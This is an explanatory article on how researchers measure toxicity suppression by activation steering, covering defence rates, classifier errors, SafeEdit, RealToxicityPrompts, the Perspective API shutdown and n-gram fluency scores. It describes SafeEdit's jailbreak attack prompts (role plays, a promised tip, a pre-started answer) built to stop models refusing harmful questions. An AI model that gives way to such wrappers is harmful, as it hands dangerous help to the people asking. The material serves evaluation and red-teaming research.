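# Defence rate and fluency in tests of activation steering against toxic text

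## Toxic text, activation steering and the two scores

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by changing the model's internal numbers while it writes. It leaves the weights, the parameters learned in training, unchanged. Researchers who test whether steering reduces toxic text often report two scores. The defence rate is the share of outputs that an automatic classifier labels non-toxic or safe. Fluency is how natural and grammatical the text is, whatever its content. The two scores belong together because steering can also damage the text, and a classifier will often label damaged text non-toxic, so a high defence rate may partly reflect damage.

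In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) call a text toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that others would probably quit the conversation. They took this definition from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. Language models pick up such writing from their training data. The researchers found a good deal of offensive material in the web text used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and showed that several models could produce toxic text even after an innocuous opening.

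### How a language model produces text

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure then picks one, typically at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it. Each token also becomes part of the input for later ones, so anything that disturbs an early choice also affects later choices.

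Steering acts inside a language model's computation, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes as a series of additions. Each token enters the model as a vector, or list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two updates to the list. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network works on the current position alone. The list at a given layer is called the hidden state. In GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, it has 1,600 entries.

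After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, so information persists from layer to layer, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) also emphasises. A vector inserted at a middle layer therefore stays in the sum that reaches the output. It also changes what the later layers compute, because they take the altered state as input.

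### The steering vector and its strength

The basic operation is a single addition:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, λ is the steering strength and h′ is the state that the model carries on with. For toxicity, the usual steering vector is a difference between two averages:

v = (mean hidden state on non-toxic examples) − (mean hidden state on toxic examples)

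Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) describe the standard recipe in *GAPS*. A researcher runs the model on both sets of examples, records the hidden states at one layer, averages each set and subtracts one average from the other to get a vector v. During generation, a few lines of code add λv to the hidden state at every step. Setting λ to zero gives the unsteered model, which is the baseline for any comparison.

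An invented example with two numbers per hidden state shows the arithmetic. If the non-toxic examples averaged (2, 1) and the toxic ones (0, 3), the steering vector would be (2, −2). At a strength of 0.5, a hidden state of (1, 2), midway between the averages, would move to (2, 1), the non-toxic average. At a strength of 5, it would move to (11, −8), far from either group.

The method began with a single pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love" to get a steering vector. Without the vector, their model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." With the vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

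A single pair of prompts can differ in many incidental ways, though. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged the difference in activations over many pairs. The prompts in each pair contained the same question and differed only in the answer letter, so most of what was unrelated to the behaviour cancelled out. *DESTEIN* (2024) applied similar reasoning to toxicity. It used GPT-4 to rephrase toxic texts respectfully while keeping their meaning, so that each pair should differ in toxicity but not in topic.

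Activation steering is appealing partly because it needs few resources. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes in its background discussion that steering vectors usually need less data than fine-tuning (further training of the weights) and take little compute to apply. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor. Users can also remove the vector or adjust its strength without changing the model's weights.

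Panickssery and colleagues found that larger steering multipliers made open-ended answers worse, as judged by both GPT-4 and human readers, so they restricted the range. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) links strong steering to hidden states that drift away from natural ones, with repetitive text as one result.

λ is easy to misread across papers because it has no fixed unit. The same λ pushes further when v is longer, and the length of v depends on the model, the layer and the examples. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore rescaled the vectors of two methods to the same length before comparing them. The sign of λ also varies between papers. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) build their vectors from features of the unwanted behaviour, so they suppress toxicity with a negative λ. From here on, a positive strength always means a push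 away from toxic text.

### Continuing a prompt and answering a harmful question

Researchers test toxicity suppression on two different tasks. One is continuation, in which the model receives the beginning of a sentence and keeps writing, as an autocomplete system would. The standard dataset for this is RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues built it from 100,000 web page sentences, with equal numbers from four bands of toxicity. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long on average, as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic. Others look harmless but tend to lead the model to write abuse, for instance because they end with an opening quotation mark.

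When GPT-2, an old model, generated 25 continuations per prompt, at least one was toxic for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones. Fereidouni and colleagues counted the toxic share of all continuations instead, and measured 6.52% for an unsteered Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model. The gap reflects the different ways of counting as well as any improvement in the models.

In the other task, someone asks the model for something harmful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for this, SafeEdit, in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*. It has 540 harmful questions, such as where to sell stolen art, in nine categories. It also has 48 attack prompts, which are text added around a question and meant to stop the model from refusing. One includes the promise of a ten-dollar tip and ends with the start of an answer. For the reference answers, the researchers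 instructed GPT-4 to apologise, decline and then explain why.

A good outcome therefore differs between the two cases. Half a sentence about a quarrel contains no request, so the right response is a non-toxic second half that fits the first. An apology and a refusal would be non-toxic but useless. After a question about counterfeiting money, a smooth and relevant continuation is a failure, and the good outcome is usually a refusal. The meaning of "toxic" also differs. Instructions for counterfeiting can be polite throughout, so a classifier built to catch insults may miss them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues judged earlier classifiers inadequate for SafeEdit and trained their own.

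The steering vector also differs. If the examples are respectful and abusive versions of the same remark, v points towards civil language, whereas if they are refusals and compliant answers to harmful questions, v points at least partly towards refusing. A vector made for one task may therefore not suit the other.

The same model can have very different defence rates on the two tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested two versions of Gemma-2-9B, one with pretraining only and one that Google had trained further to follow instructions. Without steering, the pretrained version had a defence rate of 57.63% on RealToxicityPrompts and 62.30% on SafeEdit. The instruction-trained version reached 97.41% on the first but only 70.37% on the second. By the classifier's count, it almost never continued a sentence abusively, yet it gave unsafe answers to about three attacks in ten. The paper also averages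 the two rates, which gives 83.89% for the instruction-trained version, well below its rate on RealToxicityPrompts and well above its rate on SafeEdit.

### Three outputs for one prompt

An invented example illustrates the central measurement problem. The example uses the prompt "When the new manager walked into the meeting, everyone thought he was" and three possible continuations.

| Kind of output | Continuation | Likely classifier label | Good outcome? |
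|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | a worthless idiot who should crawl back into his hole. | toxic | no |
| Fluent and non-toxic | early, because the agenda said ten o'clock. | non-toxic | yes |
| Broken | was was the meeting was the was was | non-toxic | no |

A toxicity classifier only estimates whether a text is toxic. The broken continuation contains no insult or threat, so it may well get the same label as the sentence about the agenda. If it does, both count as successes in the defence rate, and a method that turned every toxic continuation into broken text would score as well as one that turned them all into sentences like the one about the agenda.

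In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the term "pseudo-detoxification" for an apparent fall in toxicity that comes from broken replies. They give three example replies to a question about hacking a cash machine. The unsafe reply begins a step-by-step guide, the safe one apologises and says that such acts are illegal, and the broken one repeats the word "Car". Saadatinia and colleagues make the same point about steering, warning that an intervention can look successful "simply by producing degenerate text".

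A broken reply to a harmful question, such as "Car. Car. Car.", gives a would-be thief no useful information. But ordinary steering adds the same vector whatever the prompt, so a strength that ruins the answer to an attack may also ruin the answer to a harmless question. A string of repeated words is also no evidence that steering has taught the model to refuse, or even made it more likely to refuse.

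Published results are mostly averages, which do not show which kind of output produced the gain. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EasyEdit2*, a software toolkit for steering, applied the averaged-difference method to two models and measured continuations of 1,200 prompts. On Gemma-2-9B, the defence rate rose from 58.29% to 64.72%, and the fluency score, on which higher is better, rose slightly from 4.619 to 4.662. On Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, the defence rate rose further, from 58.38% to 66.88%, but fluency fell from 4.708 to 4.371. The Gemma averages show no sign of damage. The Qwen averages are consistent with at least two explanations and cannot distinguish between them. A minority of outputs may have broken and been counted as non-toxic, or the detoxification may have been real while all the outputs became slightly more monotonous.

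### Measures inherited from knowledge editing

Both scores came to steering partly from the related field of knowledge editing, which changes a small part of a model's weights. Researchers first used editing to correct facts and later to remove harmful behaviour. Xu and colleagues contrast editing with steering using their own toolkit, whose first version altered the model permanently and whose second intervenes only while the model runs. SafeEdit comes from knowledge editing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues defined its "defence success" score for edited models and paired it with a fluency score based on short word sequences. The steering studies by Wang, Xu and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues adopted both kinds of measure.

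SafeEdit used fluency, question answering and summarisation to check for side effects, but a reply did not have to be fluent to count as safe. When the researchers edited Mistral-7B with their own method, its average defence success on attacks other than the one used for the edit rose from 47.30% to 96.84%, and fluency fell from 5.34 to 4.58. The paper then averages fluency with the two other side-effect scores, which are percentages. Because the fluency score is only around 5, even a severe loss of fluency would barely change that average.

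Some of the clearest evidence on broken text, including that of Dong and colleagues, also comes from edited models, and only part of it applies to steering. A classifier receives only the finished text, so it scores a repeated word the same way whether a weight edit or a steering vector caused the repetition. But how often editing breaks text depends on settings such as the learning rate and the number of update steps, which have no direct counterpart in h′ = h + λv. The breakage rate of an edited model therefore doesn't estimate the rate under steering.

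## Computing a defence rate

To compute a defence rate, a researcher chooses a set of prompts, has the model generate text for each one and runs a classifier on the outputs. A threshold turns each classifier score into a verdict of toxic or non-toxic. The last step is to repeat everything with the unsteered model and compare the two rates. For a classifier that returns a score between 0 and 1, the formula is:

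defence rate = (number of outputs that score below the threshold) ÷ (number of outputs)

Suppose a classifier gives five outputs toxicity scores of 0.02, 0.10, 0.48, 0.55 and 0.91. With a threshold of 0.5, three of them pass and the defence rate is 60%. If steering lowers the 0.55 to 0.49, the rate rises to 80%, although that output's score has barely changed. If steering instead lowers the 0.91 to 0.60, the rate stays at 60%.

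### Defence success in SafeEdit

Wang, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate SafeEdit's 540 harmful questions, 60 in each of nine categories: offensiveness, bias, physical harm, mental harm, illegal activity, ethics, privacy, pornography and politics. They collected the 48 attack prompts from websites and earlier papers and wrote some themselves. Of these prompts, 38 set up a pretence, such as a role play or a research experiment.

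The researchers split both lists so that the test set shares no questions or attack prompts with the training set. The test set has 10 questions from each category and 15 attack prompts. Every question meets every attack prompt, which gives 10 × 9 × 15 = 1,350 inputs. The main score, defence success (DS), is:

DS = average over q and a of 1[C(f′(q + a)) = safe]

Here q is a question, a is an attack prompt, q + a is the two joined, f′ is the modified model and C is the safety classifier. The bracket equals 1 if C labels the response safe and 0 otherwise.

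In knowledge editing, a researcher edits the model on one test case and then tests it on that same case, so a high score could mean that the edit fixed a single input and nothing else. Four further scores, which the paper calls defence generalisation (DG), check for this by changing the input:

| Score | Input | What the model faces |
|---|---|---|
| DG onlyQ | q | the same question without an attack prompt |
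| DG otherA | q + a′ | the same question with a different attack prompt |
| DG otherQ | q′ + a | a different question with the same attack prompt |
| DG otherAQ | q′ + a′ | a different question and a different attack prompt |

The defence rate depends heavily on the form of the input. Before any edit, Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model, had a rate of 84.30% on the bare questions but only 21.15% on the otherAQ inputs. Three of the 48 attack prompts belong to none of the splits, and the researchers set these aside as the unfamiliar attacks, so the otherA and otherAQ scores may depend on just three wordings.

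Steering applies the same vector to every test input, so the distinction between defence success and generalisation mostly disappears. If the examples used to compute the vector exclude the test questions and attack prompts, every result measures generalisation to both. A steering paper that reports a SafeEdit defence rate should still state which form of input it used.

The classifier C is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa-large, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used it because public moderation services were inaccurate on such responses, and GPT-4 was expensive and often refused to judge them. To train and test C, they sampled 200 responses from each category, 1,800 in all. Two experts labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and a third settled disagreements. On the 300 responses kept for testing, C was right about 97% of the time,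 with about nine errors, compared with 86% for the classifier they started from.

Two smaller details can also change the defence rate. The model could write up to 600 tokens, but the classifier was trained on inputs of at most 512, so it may not process the end of a long response. Some attack prompts lead a model to return nothing. The researchers treat these empty outputs as neutral, and anyone repeating the test has to decide whether neutral counts as safe.

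### The version in EasyEdit2

Xu and colleagues use the continuation task to test the EasyEdit2 toolkit. They give the model 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, send its outputs to Perspective API and report the share that score below 0.5. To build the steering vector, they sample and adapt 2,000 online comments from a public competition on toxicity classification organised by Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that also runs Perspective API.

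| | SafeEdit | EasyEdit2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a harmful question, usually with an attack prompt | the first half of a sentence from the web |
| Size of the test | 1,350 inputs | 1,200 prompts |
| Classifier | RoBERTa, trained on responses to harmful questions | Perspective API, trained on online comments |
| Success | the label "safe" | a score below 0.5 |
| Typical good output | a refusal | a civil continuation |

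A difference between the SafeEdit and RealToxicityPrompts rates has no clear meaning, even though both are percentages of outputs and papers print them side by side, because the tests use different inputs and different judges. A model with 70% on SafeEdit is not necessarily less safe than one with 90% on RealToxicityPrompts. Averaging the two rates, as Wang, Xu and colleagues do, doesn't solve this. If a model gained ten points on one test and lost ten on the other, its average would stay the same even though it had become much worse at one of the tasks.

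Defence rates can be hard to compare even when two papers use the same prompt dataset and model. Unsteered Gemma-2-9B had almost the same defence rate on RealToxicityPrompts in Xu and colleagues' paper as in Wang, Xu and colleagues' paper. But with the averaged-difference vector at layer 24, it reached 64.72% in the first and 73.98% in the second, so the gap probably comes from the vector or its strength. A published defence rate applies to a complete set-up, which the method's name only partly identifies.

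### The worst of 25 continuations

Gehman and colleagues reported two numbers instead of a defence rate, both based on the most toxic of the 25 continuations they generated for each prompt. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

With one continuation per prompt, toxicity probability would simply be 100% minus the defence rate. With 25, the two can be far apart. If every continuation had an independent 5% chance of being toxic, the defence rate would be 95%, but the chance of at least one toxic continuation among 25 would be:

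1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.72

Toxicity probability would therefore be 72%. If instead 5% of the prompts always led to toxic text and the others never did, the defence rate would again be 95%, but toxicity probability would be 5%. Readers therefore cannot convert a published defence rate into a toxicity probability without the results for each prompt.

The defence rate is useful for estimating how much of a system's output is toxic overall. The worst-case numbers are better suited to a product in which one abusive message does serious harm and users can ask for another version as often as they like.

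### What each choice changes

**Prompt mix.** The overall defence rate is an average of the rates on each kind of prompt, weighted by how many of each kind the test contains. Suppose a model has a rate of 90% on non-toxic prompts and 50% on toxic ones. Its overall rate would be 81% on the full RealToxicityPrompts dataset, where about 22% of the prompts are toxic, and 70% on an even mix. A researcher could get a much lower rate by selecting difficult prompts. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which each of five unmodified models produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9. Researchers should explain how they selected their prompts, and separate rates for toxic and non-toxic prompts would make comparison easier.

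**Samples per prompt.** Sampling more continuations makes the defence rate more precise without changing it on average, but it raises worst-case measures such as expected maximum toxicity. For unprompted GPT-2, that measure was 0.44 over 25 samples and about 0.65 over 100.

Longer outputs leave more room for something toxic, so the defence rate will tend to fall as length grows. Gehman and colleagues let models write up to 20 tokens, but Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) observed in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that 20 tokens can provide too little context to judge an output. A fixed cut-off can also split a word and leave a vulgar fragment, as when "assistant" is cut to "ass". They therefore also tested longer samples and removed unfinished sentences from the end. The classifier and human raters tended to agree more as length increased.

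Perspective API scores only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 85 words, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note in their position paper *Bye Bye Perspective API*. Abuse that starts later in the output does not affect the score.

**Greedy or random decoding.** Gehman and colleagues used nucleus sampling, in which the model draws each token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) compared steering methods using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. With greedy decoding, a difference between two methods can't come from random token choices. But it yields only one continuation per prompt, and a toxic continuation that would appear one time in ten under sampling may never appear. If a product uses sampling, a defence rate measured with sampling is closer to what its users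 would see.

Raising the toxicity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reclassifies every output that scores between those values as a success. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found that researchers often pick thresholds such as 0.7 ad hoc and don't report them. Publishing the raw scores would let readers recompute the rate at any threshold.

**Baseline near the ceiling.** The instruction-trained Gemma-2-9B already had a defence rate of 97.41% on RealToxicityPrompts without steering, so no method could add more than 2.59 points. If that test had 1,200 outputs, only about 31 counted as toxic, and a few classifier errors could change which method ranked first. Near the ceiling, the share of toxic outputs that a method removes is easier to interpret than the gain in points. A rise from 97% to 98.5% halves the number of toxic outputs, as does a rise from 60% to 80%. But the first result rests on far fewer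 toxic outputs, so it needs a larger test to support it.

### Sampling error

A defence rate from a limited number of prompts is an estimate, and it would come out slightly differently with another set of prompts of the same kind. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a rate p from n independent outputs, it is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With one output for each of 1,200 prompts, the EasyEdit2 rate of 64.72% has a standard error of √(0.6472 × 0.3528 ÷ 1,200), or about 1.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 62% to 67%.

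A refined version of the averaged-difference vector scored 63.55%, 1.2 points lower. If the two tests were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.0 points, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. Reliably detecting a difference this small would take many thousands of prompts. The gain over the unsteered model is 6.4 points, more than three standard errors. The data therefore support the claim that steering raised the defence rate, but they provide little evidence about which vector is better.

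Both vectors were tested on the same prompts, which allows a more precise comparison. Only the prompts on which their verdicts differed contribute to the gap between them. A lead of 1.2 points is about 14 outputs. Under McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, a lead of 14 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the verdicts differed on about 50 prompts or fewer. Readers need the verdict for each prompt to check this, because the two averages don't show how many verdicts differed.

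The simple formula understates the standard error for SafeEdit, because the 1,350 test inputs reuse the same 90 questions and 15 attack prompts. A model that refuses a question under one attack is probably more likely to refuse it under another. At a rate of 70%, the formula gives a standard error of 1.2 points for 1,350 independent outputs. If all 15 outputs for a question always got the same verdict, the test would contain only 90 independent results and the standard error would be 4.8 points. The true standard error is probably between these two figures, though the shared attack prompts add another source of dependence. One remedy is to resample whole questions and whole attack prompts many times and record how much the rate varies.

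None of these calculations accounts for the classifier's mistakes. A larger test makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct the error if the classifier misses a certain kind of abuse.

### Whether the classifier measures toxicity

Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective API's ratings with their own judgements and agreed with them on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 texts generated by GPT-2. One likely reason is that the tool was trained on comments written by people, so model outputs differ from the text it was built for.

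The effect of classifier errors on the defence rate depends on their type. Let p be the true share of non-toxic outputs, a the share of non-toxic outputs that the classifier wrongly flags, and b the share of toxic outputs that it misses. Then:

measured defence rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Missed toxicity raises the measured rate, and false alarms lower it. If a and b were the same for every method, the measured rates would at least tend to rank methods correctly. But steering can change the kind of text a model writes, and a and b change with it.

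Implicit hate is the clearest example. It demeans a group through stereotypes, irony or insinuation, without slurs or open insults. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. Perspective API missed 20.9% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments, a dataset of mostly explicit abuse. It missed 55% in a dataset of human-written implicit hate and 75.4% in ToxiGen, which consists largely of machine-written implicit hate. An earlier audit, *Watching the Watchers* (2024), also found that every service it covered had difficulty detecting implicit hate.

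On these figures, a defence rate could rise without any fall in abuse. Suppose that 10% of a model's outputs are abusive and that the classifier wrongly flags 3.3% of the rest, its false alarm rate on Civil Comments. If all the abuse is explicit and the classifier misses 20.9% of it, the measured defence rate is 89.1%. If steering makes all the abuse implicit and the classifier misses 75.4% of it, the rate rises to 94.6%. This hypothetical gain of 5.5 points is close to the 6.4 points in the EasyEdit2 test, and a reader could not tell from the defence rate alone whether steering had reduced abuse or only made it implicit.

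The threshold is part of the problem. On ToxiGen, Perspective API scored the hateful text higher than the harmless one in about 83% of random pairs, even though most of the hateful texts scored below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more hateful texts, but it would also flag more harmless ones.

False alarms are more common in some kinds of text than in others. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. The services wrongly flagged replies that argue against hate, slurs that a group has reclaimed, and harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. A steering vector that made the model avoid these subjects would raise the defence rate by removing some false alarms, but it would make the model less useful without reducing abuse.

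Such a vector could plausibly arise when the vector and the classifier have learned from similar data. In the EasyEdit2 test, the examples used to build the vector came from a Jigsaw competition, and a Jigsaw classifier scored the results. If Jigsaw's annotators tended to label a certain dialect as toxic, the vector could steer the model away from that dialect and the classifier would give the output a better score. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues describe the same circularity across toxicity research, where Perspective API has often supplied both the training labels and the final scores. SafeEdit may have a related weakness. Its safe reference answers open with an apology and a refusal, and a classifier trained on such answers might treat the apology itself as a sign of safety.

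Human ratings offer an independent check. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each continuation from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, with and without detoxification. They tested three approaches: filtering the training data, filtering the outputs, and an early technique that adjusted hidden states with the help of a toxicity classifier. Average toxicity fell in both the human ratings and Perspective API's scores, which broadly confirmed that the methods worked.

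The agreement did not hold for outputs with high scores. After strong detoxification, people judged most of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The researchers questioned whether lowering the automatic score further would reduce toxicity as people perceive it. The study dates from 2021 and none of its methods added a fixed vector, so its percentages don't apply to current steering research. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard, because the raters agreed with one another only moderately.

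The underlying pattern should nevertheless hold for any method that makes toxic text rare. Gehman and colleagues read a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, however, Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic. If the true share of toxic outputs is t, Bayes' rule converts a score s into a probability as follows:

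probability of being toxic = st ÷ (st + (1 − s)(1 − t))

A score of 0.7 means a 70% probability that an output is toxic when half of the outputs are toxic, but only 21% when one in ten is. These figures assume that the classifier responds to model outputs as it did to the calibration texts, which is doubtful, so they are only illustrative. But the more toxic text a method removes, the larger the proportion of false alarms among the outputs that the classifier still flags.

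Using several classifiers is a cheaper check than human rating. Makarov scored toxicity with three of them to compare the standard steering vector with a new, more elaborate method. By the main classifier, the new method left less toxicity on both of the small models in the study. The other two classifiers gave the same result for Granite-3.1-2B, an IBM model, but only one of them did for Gemma-2-2B. Agreement between classifiers is weaker evidence if they were all trained on the same comments, so at least one should be trained on different data.

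### The closure of Perspective API

Researchers will soon be unable to compute the EasyEdit2 version of the defence rate, because it depends on Perspective API. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues identified 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

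Scores from different dates were already hard to compare, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public record of changes. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of the model in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. According to a summary by Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed in the other direction, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. If the number of a model's outputs scored as toxic also fell by 49%, an unsteered defence rate of 58% would become about 79% with no change to the text.

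Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to publish their models' outputs, record the date of scoring and rescore older outputs before comparing methods. They considered a comparison unsafe if the older outputs were unavailable. Once Perspective API closes, nobody will be able to rescore outputs with it. A steering result from 2025 will remain comparable with new work only if its outputs still exist and someone scores both the old and new outputs with a new classifier.

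Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to measure how closely a new classifier matches Perspective, but not to score new outputs. The obvious replacements also have drawbacks. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so it shares much of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but the company can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Open-weight guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma use a definition of harm written in the prompt, so small wording changes can alter the defence rate.

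For new evaluations, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers. A steering study that follows this advice would name the exact version of its classifier, publish any policy prompt and score the steered and unsteered outputs with the same version. Its defence rates would still not be comparable with older rates from Perspective API.

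## Measuring fluency

Papers on activation steering use "fluency" for several measurements. Some count repeated word sequences, some record how well a language model predicts the text, and others are ratings by people or by a model. A text can score well on one measure and badly on another, so a fluency figure means little unless the reader knows how the researchers computed it.

### N-gram entropy

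An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, so a bigram has two and a trigram has three. N-gram entropy is a diversity score that depends on how evenly a text's n-grams are distributed. SafeEdit, EasyEdit2 and the steering study by Wang, Xu and colleagues use it as their measure of "fluency". Wang, Zhang and colleagues took it from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) by Meng, Bau and colleagues, which presented ROME, a method for changing single facts in a model.

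For n-grams of one length, the entropy is:

Hₙ = −Σ f(k) log₂ f(k)

Here f(k) is the share of the text's n-grams that are n-gram k, and the sum runs over all the different n-grams in the text. The fluency score is a weighted average of the bigram and trigram entropies:

fluency = ⅓H₂ + ⅔H₃

*Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), another paper on model editing, gives the weights as 2/3 and 4/3 and adds the two terms. These weights sum to 2, so the result is twice the weighted average. The published scores fit the halved weights, 1/3 and 2/3, better. Meng and colleagues report 626.6 for unedited GPT-2 XL, evidently in hundredths, which makes 6.27 bits. A text with 77 equally common n-grams would have that entropy, which is plausible for a generated paragraph. With the larger weights, the same score would correspond to fewer than nine equally common n-grams.

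"The cat sat on the mat" has five bigrams and four trigrams, all different. Its entropies are log₂ 5 = 2.32 and log₂ 4 = 2, so its score is 2.11. "Cat cat cat cat cat cat" has only one kind of bigram and one kind of trigram, so both entropies are log₂ 1 = 0 and its score is 0. "Mat the on cat sat the" has the words of the first sentence in a meaningless order, but its bigrams and trigrams are also all different, so it also scores 2.11.

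N-gram entropy detects heavy repetition but cannot distinguish a sentence from shuffled words. *AlphaEdit* (2024) accurately describes it as a measure of excessive repetition. A later replication, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), treats the same score as a proxy for naturalness and linguistic quality, but the formula does not support that interpretation.

Meng and colleagues found early evidence of this limit when they asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from models edited with ROME and with a constrained form of fine-tuning. The two methods had almost the same entropy, 6.22 and 6.21, but the volunteers rated ROME's text as somewhat less fluent. The researchers concluded that ROME caused a loss of fluency that their other metrics did not capture. Even visible repetition can have only a small effect on the average. One editing method produced a sample that ended by repeating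 the word "medicine" over and over, but the method's average score was 5.87, compared with 6.27 for the unedited model.

The average also doesn't show how the drop in fluency is spread across outputs. The 7% fall in Qwen-2.5-7B's score in the EasyEdit2 test could come from about 7% of the outputs collapsing into one repeated word while the rest stayed the same, or from every output losing about a fifth of its variety, measured as the equivalent number of equally common n-grams.

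Researchers should compute the entropy of each output and then average, because pooling the outputs can hide repetition within each one. If ten equally long outputs each consisted of a single word repeated, and the word was different in each, every output would have an entropy of 0, but the pooled text would have an entropy of more than 3 bits.

### Why a short refusal can look disfluent

The score also depends on length. The entropy of a text with N n-grams is at most log₂ N, which it reaches when all of them differ. A short text therefore gets a low score however well written it is. This matters for SafeEdit, where the desired output is often a short refusal.

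A broken, repetitive reply can get a higher fluency score than a clean refusal. A tokeniser that separates contractions and punctuation splits the stock refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." into 12 tokens, which give 11 bigrams and 10 trigrams. The refusal scores about 3.4, the maximum for its length. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also print a broken reply from an edited Mistral-7B, which repeats one 15-word sentence about the law on stolen goods. With its full stop, the sentence has 16 tokens, so the loop contains 16 different bigrams and 16 different trigrams. If the loop continues for long enough, it scores about 4.0.

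Length could explain some puzzling figures in the SafeEdit paper. To compare its editing method with ordinary training, the paper includes an additional test with these results:

| Method | Llama-2 fluency | Llama-2 question answering (%) | Mistral fluency | Mistral question answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.16 | 55.15 | 5.60 | 51.24 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.27 | 54.63 | 4.89 | 10.25 |
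| Preference training (DPO) | 3.59 | 50.14 | 5.38 | 6.12 |
| The paper's editing method | 6.16 | 51.62 | 4.34 | 42.88 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, almost halved the fluency score of Llama-2-7B-Chat, to 3.27. The model may have learned to refuse briefly, since this score is close to that of the 12-token refusal. Losing the ability to write should also have hurt its other abilities, but its question answering hardly changed and its summarisation score rose from 22.29 to 24.05. The unmodified model scored 6.16 even though it gave safe answers to about two thirds of the inputs, so a refusal doesn't lower the score unless it is short or repetitive.

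The reference answers used for training usually add a reason after the apology, and an answer with one such sentence would score about 4.4. The average of 3.27 therefore suggests that the model often stopped after the apology, or that some outputs were nearly empty or looping. A 10-token phrase repeated to the end would score about 3.3. The reported figures don't show which explanation is right, but output lengths and a few samples would.

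In the Mistral columns, fluency fell only slightly after fine-tuning and DPO while question answering collapsed, so the fluency score looks even less like a general measure of quality. A researcher who used n-gram entropy alone would rank the damage to the two models in the wrong order.

Dividing each score by the maximum for a text of that length would remove much of the problem. The refusal would then score 1, and ten repetitions of the 16-token sentence would score about 0.55. Reporting the average length next to the raw score would also help.

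### Perplexity under an outside model

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i in a text of n tokens, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model.

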